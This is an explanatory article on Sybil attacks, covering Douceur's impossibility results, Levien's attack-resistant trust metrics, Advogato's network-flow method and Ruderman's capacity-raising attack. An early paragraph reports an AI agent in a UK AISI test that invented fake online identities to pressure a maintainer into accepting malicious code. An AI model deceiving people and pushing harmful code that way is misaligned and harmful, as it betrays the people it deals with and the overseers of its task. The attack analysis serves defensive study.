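# Sybil attacks and the limits of attack-resistant trust metrics

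## What is a Sybil attack, and why is it hard to rule out?

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities on an online system and passes them off as separate parties. This threatens any system that relies on each identity being a separate party, such as sites that rank products by votes, conferences that recruit reviewers through an open form, and networks that store a file with several strangers in case one of them loses it. Trust metrics are a family of defences that use a record of who vouches for whom to compute which identities to accept. Some trust metrics have a proven limit on how many fake identities an attacker can get accepted.

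Suppose a forum for programmers admits a newcomer once five members have approved. A newcomer applies, five members approve, and the forum lets the newcomer in. But one person, Mallory, runs all six accounts. The forum followed its rule exactly, but the five approvals reflect only the applicant's own opinion.

Something similar happens in AI research. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities, which staff of the peer-review platform OpenReview uncovered in 2024 and 2025. Dishonest researchers would sign up under the names and publication records of real colleagues, try to get assigned to review papers they had written themselves, and then praise those papers. Some ran several such profiles to improve their odds. In 2026 an AI agent tried a similar tactic during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security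 Institute (AISI). According to an AISI statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given its agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters.

### One small trust graph

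An entity is a real party, such as a person or an organisation. An identity is a name or account under which an entity appears. A Sybil is one of several identities that a single entity passes off as separate parties. Mallory, an attacker, is one entity with six identities, and each of the six is a Sybil.

A trust graph represents the forum as a network, with a node for each identity and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first vouches for the second. The founder, S, vouches for A and B. A vouches for C, and B vouches for C and D. These five are honest people with one account each. D talked to M1 in a chat room, liked the conversation, and vouched for M1. Mallory made M1 to M5 all vouch for one another and for N.

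The founder is the seed, the node that the system trusts from the start and from which trust spreads. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) divides nodes into three categories. Good nodes (S, A, B and C) behave well and have not vouched for any bad node. Confused nodes (D) behave well but have vouched for a bad node. Bad nodes (M1 to M5, and N) belong to the attacker.

An attack edge connects an honest node and an attacker's node, and its direction matters. Mallory can add an arrow from M3 to the founder without anyone's consent, so arrows in that direction should count for nothing. But Mallory had to fool D to get the arrow from D to M1. Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, distinguishes two ways to get arrows from honest nodes. The attacker can trick a victim into one endorsement, for instance with a forged email from a friend, or take over the victim's ability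 to endorse, for instance by stealing a signing key. Stealing a key is usually harder, but it lets the attacker create as many arrows from the victim's node as they like.

### Why five names are not five parties

Asking several parties helps because they are unlikely to fail together. If each of five hosts independently loses a file with probability one in ten, the chance that all five lose it is one in 100,000. If a single machine answers under all five names, the chance is one in ten again, and the file's owner doesn't know. The same attack defeats systems that keep a sensitive task secret by splitting it among several hosts, because a machine that holds all the names sees the whole task.

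John Douceur of Microsoft Research started from this point in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the paper that gave the attack its name. His colleague Brian Zill suggested the term, which comes from *Sybil*, F. R. Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with what psychiatrists now call dissociative identity disorder.

Douceur deliberately chose a model that favors the defender. Entities communicate by broadcasting messages into a shared cloud, and every message reaches everyone within a bounded time. Honest entities follow the rules and present one identity each, while faulty ones may do anything their resources allow. Everyone has public-key cryptography, so an identity can be a short fingerprint of a public key, which nobody else can forge and which stays the same across conversations. The cryptography cannot show that two keys have different owners, since anyone can generate a second key.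 The problem is to decide which identities a given honest entity, called the local entity, should accept.

A participant in a network has three possible sources of information about a stranger: a trusted agency, its own tests, and the word of others. Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" examines what a participant can learn from the other two when there is no trusted agency.

### Testing strangers directly

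Two identities can prove directly that they are two entities only by performing a task that one entity could not manage alone. Such tasks test resources, and Douceur describes three. The local entity can call for replies and accept only those that arrive within a short window, which strains the attacker's bandwidth. It can give each identity a large block of random data to store and then ask for excerpts. Or it can give each identity a random number and ask for text to put before and after it so that a standard scrambling function (a hash) returns a value ending in a certain number of zeros. This puzzle takes many guesses to solve but almost no time to check.

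These tests don't show how many separate owners are behind the identities. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest machine that the system wants to admit, so an attacker with eight times that machine's resources can solve eight puzzles at once and pass as eight participants. Douceur's first result is that an attacker can present as many identities as the ratio of its resources to those of a minimally capable entity. The test also limits how many identities an attacker can present, which is useful, but that limit rises with the attacker's resources.

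Commercial sites use a cruder test of the same kind when they require a phone number that can receive a code. People sell these verifications for fake accounts, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) lists the prices. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. A thousand fake British accounts therefore cost about $100, and a thousand Japanese ones nearly $5,000. Not every purchase works. The researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. These prices discourage casual cheats but do little to stop anyone to whom a thousand votes are worth more than the accounts cost.

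The second result is that a single attacker with one ordinary computer can get any number of identities accepted if the local entity tests them one after another. Mallory can solve the puzzle as M1 on Monday, then use the same computer to solve it as M2 on Tuesday. The phone market relies on a similar kind of reuse. According to a researcher on the Cambridge team, one SIM card can serve for hundreds of different platforms. To stop Mallory, the local entity must test every candidate at the same time, which is awkward in a network that people can join at any time.

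Testing storage is a partial solution, because the local entity can keep asking for fresh excerpts of the stored data for months and drop any identity that fails. But for the test to prove anything, the data must fill most of a participant's disk, which leaves little space for other uses.

### Letting accepted identities vouch

Because testing everyone at once is so demanding, a system might share the work by accepting a newcomer if enough already accepted identities vouch for it. Call the required number *q*. Douceur's third result is that a group of attackers can then get an unlimited number of fakes accepted if the group has at least *q* members, or if its combined resources at least equal those of *q* minimally capable entities plus one more for each attacker. The extra allowance is for rounding, since an attacker with the resources of 2.9 minimally capable entities can still pass only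 two tests.

With the forum's threshold of five, an attacker group needs as much computing power as the weakest member's machine multiplied by five plus the number of attackers. Mallory works alone, so a computer six times as powerful as that machine is enough. M1 to M5 can then all pass the puzzle in the same minute, as five honest strangers would. Once accepted, they can vouch for N, N2 and even N2000 without Mallory having to solve another puzzle. Two attackers would need the combined power of seven minimal machines, but five attackers would need only one ordinary machine each.

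An attacker therefore has to meet the threshold only once, and can then add any number of fakes. Raising the threshold makes this harder but also excludes honest participants. If the forum in the small graph above required even two members to vouch for each person, it would admit no one except the founder. Only the founder vouches for A and B, only B vouches for D, and the two participants who vouch for C would themselves be excluded. The problem gets worse as the network grows, because a larger network will probably contain more dishonest participants. If one participant in a hundred is dishonest and they all collude, a network of 1,000 needs a threshold above ten and a network of 100,000 needs one above a thousand.

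The fourth result shows that even an attacker with no unusual resources can obtain multiple identities. Suppose the forum has 20 honest members, who test newcomers whenever it suits them, and the threshold is still five vouchers. Mallory, now using the weakest computer in the network, sorts the 20 into four groups of five. The first group meets M1 on Monday, the second meets M2 on Tuesday, and so on through Thursday. Each identity then has five honest members who sincerely vouch for it. In general, the attacker gets as many identities as there are separate groups of size *q* among the honest members. With four identities per faulty entity, a system that can tolerate faults in a third of its identities can tolerate faults in only a twelfth of its entities.

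The damage in this case can exceed the constant number of fakes that Douceur describes, because his third and fourth results combine. With 25 honest members instead of 20, Mallory gets five identities accepted by Friday, which meets the threshold, so M1 to M5 can then vouch for anyone. Whenever the number of honest members is at least the square of the threshold, even the weakest possible attacker can get an unlimited number of fakes accepted.

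Honest members can prevent this by all testing at the same time, but then an honest newcomer must be able to answer many testers at once. This is probably impossible with storage, because a bit that holds one tester's data cannot hold another's. With puzzles, the newcomer can join the random numbers from all the testers into one string and find a single solution that works for every tester. Douceur's puzzle allows text on both sides of the number for this reason. Mallory could try the same shortcut to answer for two fakes together, but a tester who compared their answers would find the same string in both.

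### What follows, and what does not

Douceur concludes that without a logically centralised authority, a Sybil attack is always possible except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions of resource parity and coordination among entities". All entities must have nearly identical resources, and they must all validate every identity in the system simultaneously. Where they rely on vouchers, the number required must exceed the number of faulty entities in the system. The proofs are a few lines each and hold as stated, but calling the conditions unrealistic is an engineering judgement about large networks of strangers. A dozen laboratories with matching machines and a shared timetable could plausibly meet them.

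The authority may not be obvious. A system that tells its participants apart by internet address depends on the body that allocates addresses, and one that uses keys built into hardware depends on whoever issues them. Douceur warns that an apparently unrelated change to the mechanism can undo the security of everything that relies on it. The fake reviewers illustrate the problem. All 94 had confirmed control of an email address, and 92 of the addresses belonged to reputable universities. In many cases, the culprit had used a university's own facility for creating aliases to make one that resembled the name of somebody else there.

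*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could completely eliminate the attack, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each entity gets exactly one certificate. In practice, someone has to check this by hand or in person, and later detect lost and stolen identities. Schemes that issue one credential per person, or tie each AI agent to someone accountable for it, require the same work.

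There are two ways to resist the conclusion without disputing the proofs. One is to add something the model leaves out. Bazzi and Konjevod, in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, observe that real entities have locations. If two honest machines are some distance apart, a single attacker may be less than half that distance from one of them. The attacker can delay its replies to appear farther away, but it cannot make a signal travel faster, so none of its identities can pass as a near neighbour of the other machine. Someone who stores a file with ten identities close to each machine can therefore be sure that at least ten distinct entities hold it, without knowing which ten, and that is often enough for redundancy. This method depends on message delays that track distance reasonably well.

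The other way is to accept that some fakes will get in. Levien, who built the trust metric behind Advogato, a community site for free-software developers, cites Douceur's paper as using attacks on poor trust metrics to argue "(incorrectly)" that a centralised identity service is necessary. He concedes that his own kind of metric, which judges all the nodes in one computation, cannot stop individual hostile nodes from getting in, but claims it can strictly limit how many do. That may be enough for a forum, where three trolls among a thousand members would be a nuisance but three thousand would ruin it.

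A limit of this kind depends on the honest people the attacker has fooled, since it cannot depend on computing power. Ruderman uses "attack resistance" to mean roughly that the confused nodes limit the attacker's success, and that extra pseudonyms do not raise this limit, however cleverly Mallory connects them. In the small graph, Mallory has fooled only D.

The approach also needs a seed. Without one, Mallory could duplicate every honest account and its endorsements, and no rule based only on the graph's shape could tell the originals from the copies. Levien therefore assumes some initial trust that Douceur's strangers lack, though much less than a central identity service would require. The founder has to know a few honest people but doesn't have to certify that everyone on the forum has only one account. A metric with a low bound on fakes can still be useless. As Ruderman notes, one that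 accepts only the seed admits no fakes.

Levien and Douceur disagree mainly about the vouching result. Douceur proved it for one particular rule, which accepts a newcomer if *q* accepted identities approve, considering each newcomer separately. Levien thinks the weakness comes from judging newcomers one at a time.

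## Why does checking each newcomer separately fail?

The simplest trust metric accepts everyone connected to the seed by a chain of endorsements. In the small graph above, it would admit all six fakes because of D's one mistake, and a thousand more if Mallory connected them through M1. Levien points out that the risk grows with the community, because every accepted member could make the same mistake.

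One repair is to limit the chain to *k* steps. D is two steps from the founder, M1 is three, and the other fakes are four. A limit of two keeps out every fake, a limit of three admits only M1, and a limit of four admits them all. According to Ruderman, the rule fails if the attacker fools anyone within *k* − 2 steps of the founder, because the first fake is then at most *k* − 1 steps away and can vouch for any number of others within the limit. With a limit of three, Mallory would have to fool A or B. With a limit of two, she would have to fool the founder, but the forum could never grow beyond friends of the founder's friends.

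Twigg and Dimmock note in *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models* that X.509, a standard for digital certificates, essentially uses a length limit, though it also relies on a few certification authorities that are supposed to be hard to compromise. If all nodes are equally easy to attack, one stolen key defeats the metric with or without the limit. More elaborate formulas often do no better. One metric multiplies the number of complaints against a peer by the number it has filed, and accepts the peer if the result stays close to the average. An attacker with one stolen account can file enough complaints against a peer to change the verdict.

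### Stealing a key or fooling its owner

Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, asked how well any metric could possibly resist attack. They studied encrypted communication, where a sender needs Jack's public key to write to him in secret. An attacker who passes off another key as Jack's can read the message. Levien and Aiken call such a false pairing of name and key a forgery.

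Their network contains two kinds of certificate. A binding certificate states that a particular key belongs to Jack. A delegation certificate states that its issuer trusts certificates signed by a particular key. In what they call a node attack, the attacker steals a victim's key and can issue both kinds. In an edge attack, the attacker tricks the victim but gets only a delegation to a bad key, and so needs at least one more key between the victim and the forgery.

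In both attacks, the attacker can also block the delivery of honest certificates. Levien and Aiken measure an attack by the number of keys attacked, and its success by the share of users who accept the forgery. They calculate the metric separately for each user, with that user as the seed. A metric could score well by rejecting everyone, so they compare metrics only at settings where users accept most honest targets, such as 95% or 99%.

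### The copying argument

Among the five honest members of the small graph, before D met M1, A and B both vouch for C. If Mallory steals the keys of A and B, blocks their endorsements of C, and uses both keys to endorse N instead, the new graph has exactly the same shape as the old one, with N in C's place. A metric that depends only on the graph's shape must therefore accept N if it accepted C.

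Levien and Aiken generalise this to a network where exactly *d* nodes vouch for each node. If every user accepts at least 99% of the honest targets, then there must be at least one target that 99% of users accept. The attacker steals the keys of the *d* nodes that vouch for that target and substitutes a forgery, which the same 99% of users accept. Therefore, no metric based on the graph alone can reliably withstand the theft of *d* keys.

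A metric could detect the attack by keeping an old copy of the graph and checking what had changed. Levien and Aiken consider this an unfair advantage, since a real system has no certified original to compare with. They also show that the attack works on random networks, where every node has *d* vouchers chosen at random. The attacker removes a random target and steals *d* random keys to vouch for a forgery. The attacked networks have the same probability distribution as the untouched ones, so the attack leaves no statistical sign.

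In an edge attack, the attacker has to copy one layer further back, creating *d* new keys to replace Jack's *d* certifiers and tricking the people who vouched for the certifiers into vouching for the replacements. The replacements then certify the forgery. Each certifier has *d* vouchers, so the attacker has to fool *d*² people, or fewer if some people vouch for more than one certifier. Levien and Aiken write this number as α*d*², where α is the number of different people divided by *d*². In random networks α is close to 1, and they hope it exceeds 0.5 in realistic ones.

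With *d* = 3, the attacker has to steal three keys or fool up to nine people. In Levien and Aiken's example, one person vouches for two of Jack's three certifiers, so the attacker has to fool eight different people, one of them twice, and α is 8/9. With ten certifiers and an α of 0.5, the attacker has to steal ten keys or fool 50 people. But if Jack's three certifiers all depend on the same three people, fooling those three is enough.

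The extra protection against edge attacks also depends on having two kinds of certificate. The programmers' forum has only one, an endorsement that both admits a member and lets that member vouch for others, so tricking A and B into endorsing N directly would work as well for Mallory as stealing their keys.

These limits depend on how many people vouch for the target. Only B vouches for D, so if a metric accepts D, an attacker needs to steal only B's key to get a fake accepted too. The database of keys for the encryption program PGP had this weakness. About 35% of the keys in its well-connected core each had only one person vouching for them. Users had to reject a large part of the network or accept that one stolen key could fool them. Levien and Aiken conclude that every key owner would need several people to vouch for them, and that only practical experience could show whether the added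 security was worth the trouble.

### How close the metrics come to the limit

The shortest-path metric assigns more trust to targets at the end of shorter chains. An attacker can create a short chain by stealing one key or fooling one person, so the number of honest vouchers makes no difference.

Maurer's *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* assigns a probability to each statement and calculates the chance that the target is authentic. In the simplified version that Levien and Aiken analyse, every endorsement holds with the same probability, and the score is the chance that an unbroken chain connects the seed to the target. If each endorsement holds with probability 0.9, a chain of two holds with probability 0.81. With three such chains that share no endorsement, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.19³, or about 0.993.

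Chains can share a person without sharing an endorsement. Three chains may pass through the same person by different endorsements, and an attacker who steals that person's key controls all three. Levien and Aiken prove that the simplified metric ranks targets by their shortest chain when the probability is close to zero, and by the number of chains with no shared endorsement when it is close to one. In their simulations, intermediate probabilities gave intermediate performance.

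Reiter and Stubblebine (1997), in *Path Independence for Authentication in Large-Scale Systems*, avoid this problem by limiting the length of each chain and counting only chains that share no intermediate node. If a user requires three such chains, an attacker who controls two nodes can corrupt at most two of them. Finding the largest set of these chains is computationally hard, so their PathServer, a web service for PGP users, used approximations that might miss some chains but never overstated the number.

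Levien and Aiken argue that the length limit makes this metric slightly worse because it leaves honest targets with fewer qualifying chains. Users who want to accept most honest people must then require fewer chains, which allows a smaller attack to succeed.

Their own metric uses maximum flow, the largest amount of trust that can travel from the seed to the target without exceeding any node's capacity. Most nodes have a capacity of 1/*d*, and a target needs one full unit to be accepted. With *d* = 3, two stolen keys can normally pass on only two-thirds of a unit. The attack then fails because all the trust that reaches the forgery has to pass through the stolen keys, whatever the attacker builds behind them.

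Nodes near the seed need more capacity. In one of Levien and Aiken's examples, the seed vouches for only two people, so each must carry half a unit for any target to receive a whole one. An attacker who steals those two keys defeats the metric for that seed. But if every node had a capacity of one half, most attacks on any two nodes would succeed. Giving extra capacity only to nodes near the seed exposes few users, because a stolen key has that capacity only for people who vouched for it directly. In a network of 10,000 keys with *d* = 10, an attacker who steals nine keys can fool at most 90 users, or 0.9%.

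A second set of capacities improves resistance to edge attacks. In the example with eight different people behind Jack's certifiers, the certifiers and the seed's immediate contacts have a capacity of one third, and everyone else has one eighth. An edge attack cannot use Jack's certifiers directly, so the attacker usually has to fool eight people.

Levien and Aiken compare the metrics by the smallest attack that works:

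| Metric | Keys to steal | People to fool | Endorsements to obtain by trickery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maurer's metric, simplified | 1 | 1 | *d* |
| Separate chains of limited length | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| Maximum flow | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| Maximum flow, tuned for edge attacks | *d* | α*d*² | about α*d*² |
| Best possible | *d* | α*d*² | about α*d*² |

All these numbers are based on the assumption that the attacker gains nothing beyond the keys stolen and the people fooled. But separate chains may not be independent. Reiter and Stubblebine acknowledge that software generally cannot detect people who vouch in closely correlated ways, such as two close friends, and they ask users to discard suspect chains themselves. Maurer raises the same problem for two people in one organisation. His model can represent such dependencies in principle, but the size of a complete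 description grows exponentially with the number of entities.

### One theft, any number of fakes

The table shows how much effort one forgery takes. Because a scalar metric evaluates each target separately, the attacker may be able to add many more forgeries with no extra effort.

Suppose Mallory has stolen the keys of A and B. By the copying argument, the metric accepts N if A and B endorse N in place of C, and the same holds for N2. Most published trust metrics are also monotonic, which means that adding endorsements never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Mallory therefore no longer has to block the endorsements of C. A and B can endorse C, N, N2 and so on up to N2000 all at once, and a monotonic metric must accept every one.

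Maximum flow has the same weakness when the system runs a fresh calculation for each target. All the trust that passed through A and B to N is available again when the system considers N2. Douceur's rule of *q* vouchers is monotonic too, so a group of fakes that meets the threshold can keep vouching for more.

Levien calls it catastrophic failure when an attack that takes fairly little effort can get about as many bad nodes accepted as there are good ones. An optimal scalar metric makes the first fake harder to introduce but doesn't limit the total. Raising *d* from three to ten forces Mallory to steal ten keys instead of three, but Mallory can then add two thousand fakes without stealing any more.

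Twigg and Dimmock measure this as the number of victims per successful fake. An attacker who steals three keys to introduce 2,000 fakes needs 0.0015 victims per fake. They prove that when an attacker introduces *n* fakes, a metric's resistance per fake lies between its resistance to a single fake and that number divided by *n*. It is at the upper bound if each new fake requires new victims, and at the lower bound if the original victims are enough for all of them. They left open whether any metric could keep the number of victims per fake constant as the number of fakes grew.

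### Judging everyone together

A group metric judges all the nodes in one computation, so it can make candidates compete for a limited amount of trust. Suppose D's position in the graph lets D bring in at most two other members. If M1 and M2 take both places, Mallory can create M3 to M2000 without getting any of them accepted through D. A metric that uses maximum flow isn't necessarily a group metric. Levien and Aiken's 1998 metric runs a separate calculation for each target, although Twigg and Dimmock class it as a group metric because it draws on the whole graph. Levien later used maximum flow to judge all the nodes together in Advogato.

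Competition for places makes the metric non-monotonic, because a new endorsement can cause someone else to lose their membership. If D vouches for an honest newcomer, that person might take a place from M1 or from another honest member. Advogato's metric still provides a weaker guarantee that adding endorsements never reduces the total number of people accepted, although it may change who they are.

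Monotonic metrics also have practical advantages that a group metric lacks. A user can accept a target after seeing only a small part of the graph, because the missing endorsements could not reverse the decision. An attacker who hides endorsements can cause rejections but cannot get anyone accepted whom the full graph would exclude. With a group metric, hiding an honest candidate's endorsements might free a place for a fake, so the system needs the entire graph.

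Levien proposes that the bottleneck property makes a metric attack-resistant. Under this property, the total trust crossing an endorsement from one node to another must not change significantly when the nodes beyond it change their own endorsements. In the small graph, Mallory can rearrange everything behind M1, but the total crossing from D to M1 must stay about the same, so adding fakes only divides it further. As the fakes multiply, PageRank gives each one a lower score, and Advogato becomes less likely to accept any particular one. Scalar metrics lack the property because each new target adds to the total trust the attacker receives.

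Levien informally conjectured, but did not prove, that every attack-resistant metric has the bottleneck property. A proof would first need to define "not significantly" exactly. The property also does not specify how much trust crosses from D to M1, so D's single mistake could let in two fakes or two hundred, depending on how the metric assigns capacity.

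## How many fakes can a network-flow metric let in?

In Advogato's metric, the number of fakes that D's mistake can let in depends on how far D is from the seed, because each member's capacity shrinks with distance. If D has a capacity of three, D keeps one unit of trust and has two left for others, so the mistake can let in at most two fakes. The proof of this limit uses a standard result about flows through networks.

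### Maximum flow and minimum cut

A flow network is like a network of pipes that carries water from a source to a sink. Each pipe has a capacity, the most water it can carry per second, and each junction passes on exactly as much water as it receives. The maximum flow is the most water that can get from the source to the sink each second.

The Ford-Fulkerson algorithm finds the maximum flow one route at a time. It looks for any route from the source to the sink that still has room, fills it, and repeats until none is left. A new route may also run backwards along a pipe that already carries water, which cancels some of the earlier flow and redirects it. Without this option, a poor early choice of route could keep the algorithm from reaching the maximum.

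A cut divides the junctions into two groups, with the source in one and the sink in the other. The capacity of the cut is the total capacity of the pipes that lead from the source's group to the sink's group. All the water has to cross from one group to the other, so the flow cannot exceed the capacity of any cut. If only three pipes lead out of the source, each with a capacity of two, at most six units can reach the sink, however the rest of the network is arranged.

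The max-flow min-cut theorem states that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. Limiting an attacker requires only the simpler fact that no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut it crosses. If a narrow cut separates the seed from the attacker's nodes, the attacker cannot receive more trust than that cut can carry, regardless of the nodes and edges on the far side.

### How Advogato chooses its members

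Levien described the method in February 2000, on a page that a blogger later reposted as *Advogato's Trust Metric concept* (2007). The site had an artificial seed node, which vouched for four real accounts. The software measured how many steps each account was from the seed by the shortest chain of endorsements, and assigned capacities by distance:

| Steps from the seed | Capacity | Most others the node can bring in |
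|---|---|---|
| 0 (the seed) | 800 | 799 |
| 1 | 200 | 199 |
| 2 | 200 | 199 |
| 3 | 50 | 49 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 0 |

Standard flow algorithms limit the capacity of pipes, but these capacities belong to nodes, so Advogato splits each node into an entrance and an exit. A node with capacity *c* has a pipe of capacity *c* − 1 from its entrance to its exit, and a pipe of capacity one from its entrance to a shared sink. Each endorsement becomes a pipe of unlimited capacity from the endorser's exit to the endorsed node's entrance.

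The software then computes the maximum flow from the seed to the sink and accepts every node that sends its one unit to the sink. The total flow equals the number of accepted nodes, so maximising it accepts as many nodes as the capacities allow.

The metric should also let a node pass on trust only if it accepts that node. Advogato ensures this by always choosing the shortest route that has room. The route from a node's entrance straight to the sink is shorter than any route through its exit to someone else, so the node gets its own unit first. Later routes never take that unit away. Each route adds one accepted node and requires at most one search through the endorsements, so the computation is fast. In *Attack Resistant Trust Metric Metadata HOWTO*, Levien (2002) reported that the computation took about 180 milliseconds for a graph of a few thousand nodes. Reading the members' files from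 disk could take a minute.

### Why the number of fakes doesn't matter

Suppose the programmers' forum uses this method with smaller capacities: ten for the founder, five for A and B, three for C and D, two for anyone three steps away, and one for everyone else. The founder keeps one unit and sends two to A and four to B. A keeps one and sends one to C. B keeps one and sends three to D. D keeps one and sends two to M1, who keeps one and sends the other to M2.

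The forum accepts seven members, two of them fake. The founder could have supplied three more units, but they could reach Mallory's accounts only through D, who has no capacity left. Adding more fakes would not change the total, even if D vouched for all of them directly.

The five honest members' pipes to the sink carry at most five units in total, and the pipe between D's entrance and exit carries at most two. Together these pipes form a cut with a capacity of seven, so seven is the maximum flow.

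The general proof compares the trust that enters the attacker's part of the graph with the trust that leaves it. Each accepted bad node sends one unit to the sink. Some trust may also flow back to honest nodes through the attacker's endorsements. All this trust must first have come from confused nodes, because good nodes endorse no bad ones. A confused node *x* with capacity *c*ₓ can pass on at most *c*ₓ − 1 units, so:

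accepted bad nodes ≤ sum of (*c*ₓ − 1) over all confused nodes *x*.

Confused nodes that the metric rejects pass on no flow, so the sum only needs to include the accepted ones. The formula does not include the number of bad nodes.

A single mistaken endorsement may let in fewer fakes than this, because the first fake also has a limited capacity. Suppose Mallory fools an Advogato member two steps from the seed. The member can pass on 199 units, but the fake is three steps from the seed and can receive only 50. One endorsement lets in up to 50 fakes, so Mallory needs four to let in all 199. If the member is only one step from the seed, one endorsement is enough for all 199.

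*Advogato's Trust Metric concept* states more generally that the number of accepted bad nodes grows in proportion to the number of mistaken endorsements, "with a fairly small constant". This is accurate for most of the network, and someone five steps from the seed can bring in only three fakes. But a single mistake by one of the four accounts next to the seed could let fakes fill almost a quarter of the 800 places.

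### Raising the capacities during the attack

The bound is most reassuring if members with large capacities are also harder to fool, but Ruderman sees little reason to believe that someone four steps from the seed is four times as hard to fool as someone five steps away. He also found a problem that remains even if the difficulty of fooling each member exactly equals that member's capacity.

The metric assigns capacities by distance, which it measures after the attacker has added endorsements. In Ruderman's example, the capacities at successive distances are 400, 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1. The attacker, Mallory, fools one member, Y, who has a capacity of 400, and 400 distant members who have a capacity of one each. If fooling a member costs one per unit of capacity, the attack costs 800. The distant members cannot bring in anyone, so the formula seems to limit Mallory to the 399 fakes that Y can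 admit.

Mallory then gets Y to vouch for a fake, M1, and has M1 vouch for all 400 distant members. This puts the members two steps beyond Y and raises each one's capacity from one to 25. The limit becomes 400 × 24 + 399, or 9,999 fakes, for the same cost of 800.

In a blog post about the attack, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Ruderman notes that the gain grows with the square of the attacker's budget. Suppose Mallory has a budget of *b* and spends half on one member with capacity *b*/2 and half on *b*/2 distant members with a capacity of one. The capacity two steps beyond the high-capacity member is a sixteenth of that member's, or *b*/32. Multiplying this by the *b*/2 distant members gives a gain of about *b*²/64, which is 10,000 for a budget of 800.

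The post described a simpler version of the attack, in which Y vouches for the distant members directly. Matt Brubeck objected in the comments that Levien's model might not allow this. He argued that an attacker can win endorsements for bad nodes by controlling how they behave, but can't control what Y thinks of other honest members, and that Levien's proof holds if confused nodes can be tricked only into endorsing bad nodes. Ruderman replied, and Brubeck agreed, that Mallory could put a fake between Y and the distant members, as in the example above, and that the attack would then take at most four times as much effort.

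Ruderman's reply works because Advogato also measures distance along arrows from fakes to honest members. Mallory can create these arrows freely, and they can increase the capacity of the people they point to.

### How much trust can reach the fakes

Ruderman got the figure of 9,999 by putting the new capacities into the formula. It is an upper limit, and the actual number of fakes depends on how much trust reaches the people Mallory has fooled.

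Y cannot supply that much trust, because it can pass on only 399 units in total, and M1, with a capacity of 100, can send at most 99 of those to the distant members. To reach 9,999 fakes, the 400 distant members would have to receive 25 units each, or 10,000 in total, by routes that avoid Y. The seed would also have to send 400 units to Y and keep one for itself, so it would need a capacity of at least 10,401. Ruderman's example does not specify the seed's capacity, but on the real site it was 800.

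M1 can also widen the other, honest routes. The distant members started out at least five steps beyond Y, so anyone who vouched for them was at least four steps beyond Y and had at most one unit to pass on. But if M1 vouches for those people, and for the people who vouched for them, their capacities rise along with everyone else's, even if they have made no mistake.

This can let in more fakes than the original capacities would allow, even on Advogato. In a chain of six honest members, one to six steps from the seed, each member vouches for the next and the last vouches for X. The six members' capacities are 200, 200, 50, 12, 4 and 2. X is seven steps from the seed, receives one unit and can't bring in anyone.

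Mallory fools X and also Y, another of the four accounts next to the seed. Y vouches for M1, and M1 vouches for X and the last three members of the chain. X and those three members are now three steps from the seed, and each has a capacity of 50. The third member of the chain can pass on 49 units. The next three members keep one each, so X receives 46. X keeps one and has 45 left for fakes. Another 199 fakes can get in through Y, for a total of 244, although the limit based on the capacities before the attack was 199.

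Ruderman's attack therefore works on actual flows, but the number of fakes cannot keep growing with the square of the number of members fooled. Advogato's highest capacity for a member is 200. Once Mallory has fooled a member next to the seed who has that capacity, each additional distant member can add at most 49 fakes. The wider routes also share bottlenecks near the seed, because Mallory's arrows cannot raise the capacity of anyone who was already within three steps of it.

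The seed's capacity also limits the number of fakes, because Advogato can accept at most 800 nodes in one computation, including the seed and the honest members who carry trust to the fakes. For a site with about a thousand active members, this would still allow a disastrous number of fakes. Fakes near the seed would also be accepted before honest members further away, because the metric fills the shortest routes first. Raising the seed's capacity to make room for a larger community also raises the limit on fakes.

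### What remains of the theorem

The theorem is correct for the capacities that the metric uses at the end of the attack, and it can also be restated in terms of the original graph. If the closest person Mallory has fooled is *k* steps from the seed, any new shortcut to an honest member has to pass through someone Mallory has fooled and then at least one fake, so it cannot bring that member closer than *k* + 2 steps. The limit is therefore valid if fooled members within *k* + 2 steps keep their original distance and those further out are counted as exactly *k* + 2 steps away.

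On Advogato, if Mallory has fooled someone one step from the seed, each distant fooled member could bring in as many as 49 fakes instead of none. That maximum falls to 11 if the closest fooled member is two steps away, three at three steps, and one at four. If Mallory has fooled only people five or more steps away, the shortcuts don't help.

Creating more fakes still does not raise the limit, and no member can let in more than 199. But the operator can no longer assume that fooling a distant member is harmless, because one mistake near the seed increases the number of fakes that mistakes everywhere else can let in. Ruderman prefers PageRank partly because he could prove a limit for it based on scores before the attack.

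### Advogato in practice

Advogato opened in November 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the software ran the metric once for each level, ignoring certifications below that level. A member's final rank was the highest level at which the metric accepted them. Accepted members could post articles and comments and edit project information.

After about 18 months, the site had more than 1,000 active nodes and, according to Levien, extremely little trolling and spam. He called this "strong anecdotal evidence" that the metric worked. It is hard to tell how much the metric contributed, because he had no similar site without a metric for comparison, and a small forum for programmers may not have attracted many determined attackers. The site did show that people would enter endorsements by hand if they got something in return. Levien also proposed measuring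 the average capacity of accepted members, which would indicate how vulnerable the site was to an attack on random accounts, but his thesis draft gives no figure.

Someone registered a fake account as "rms", the initials of Richard Stallman, a leader of the free software movement. By December 2004, 288 users had certified the account as a Master, the fourth-highest count on the site, and the metric accepted it at that level. At least one of the 288 suspected that the account was not Stallman's but certified it anyway because he felt that Stallman deserved the recognition.

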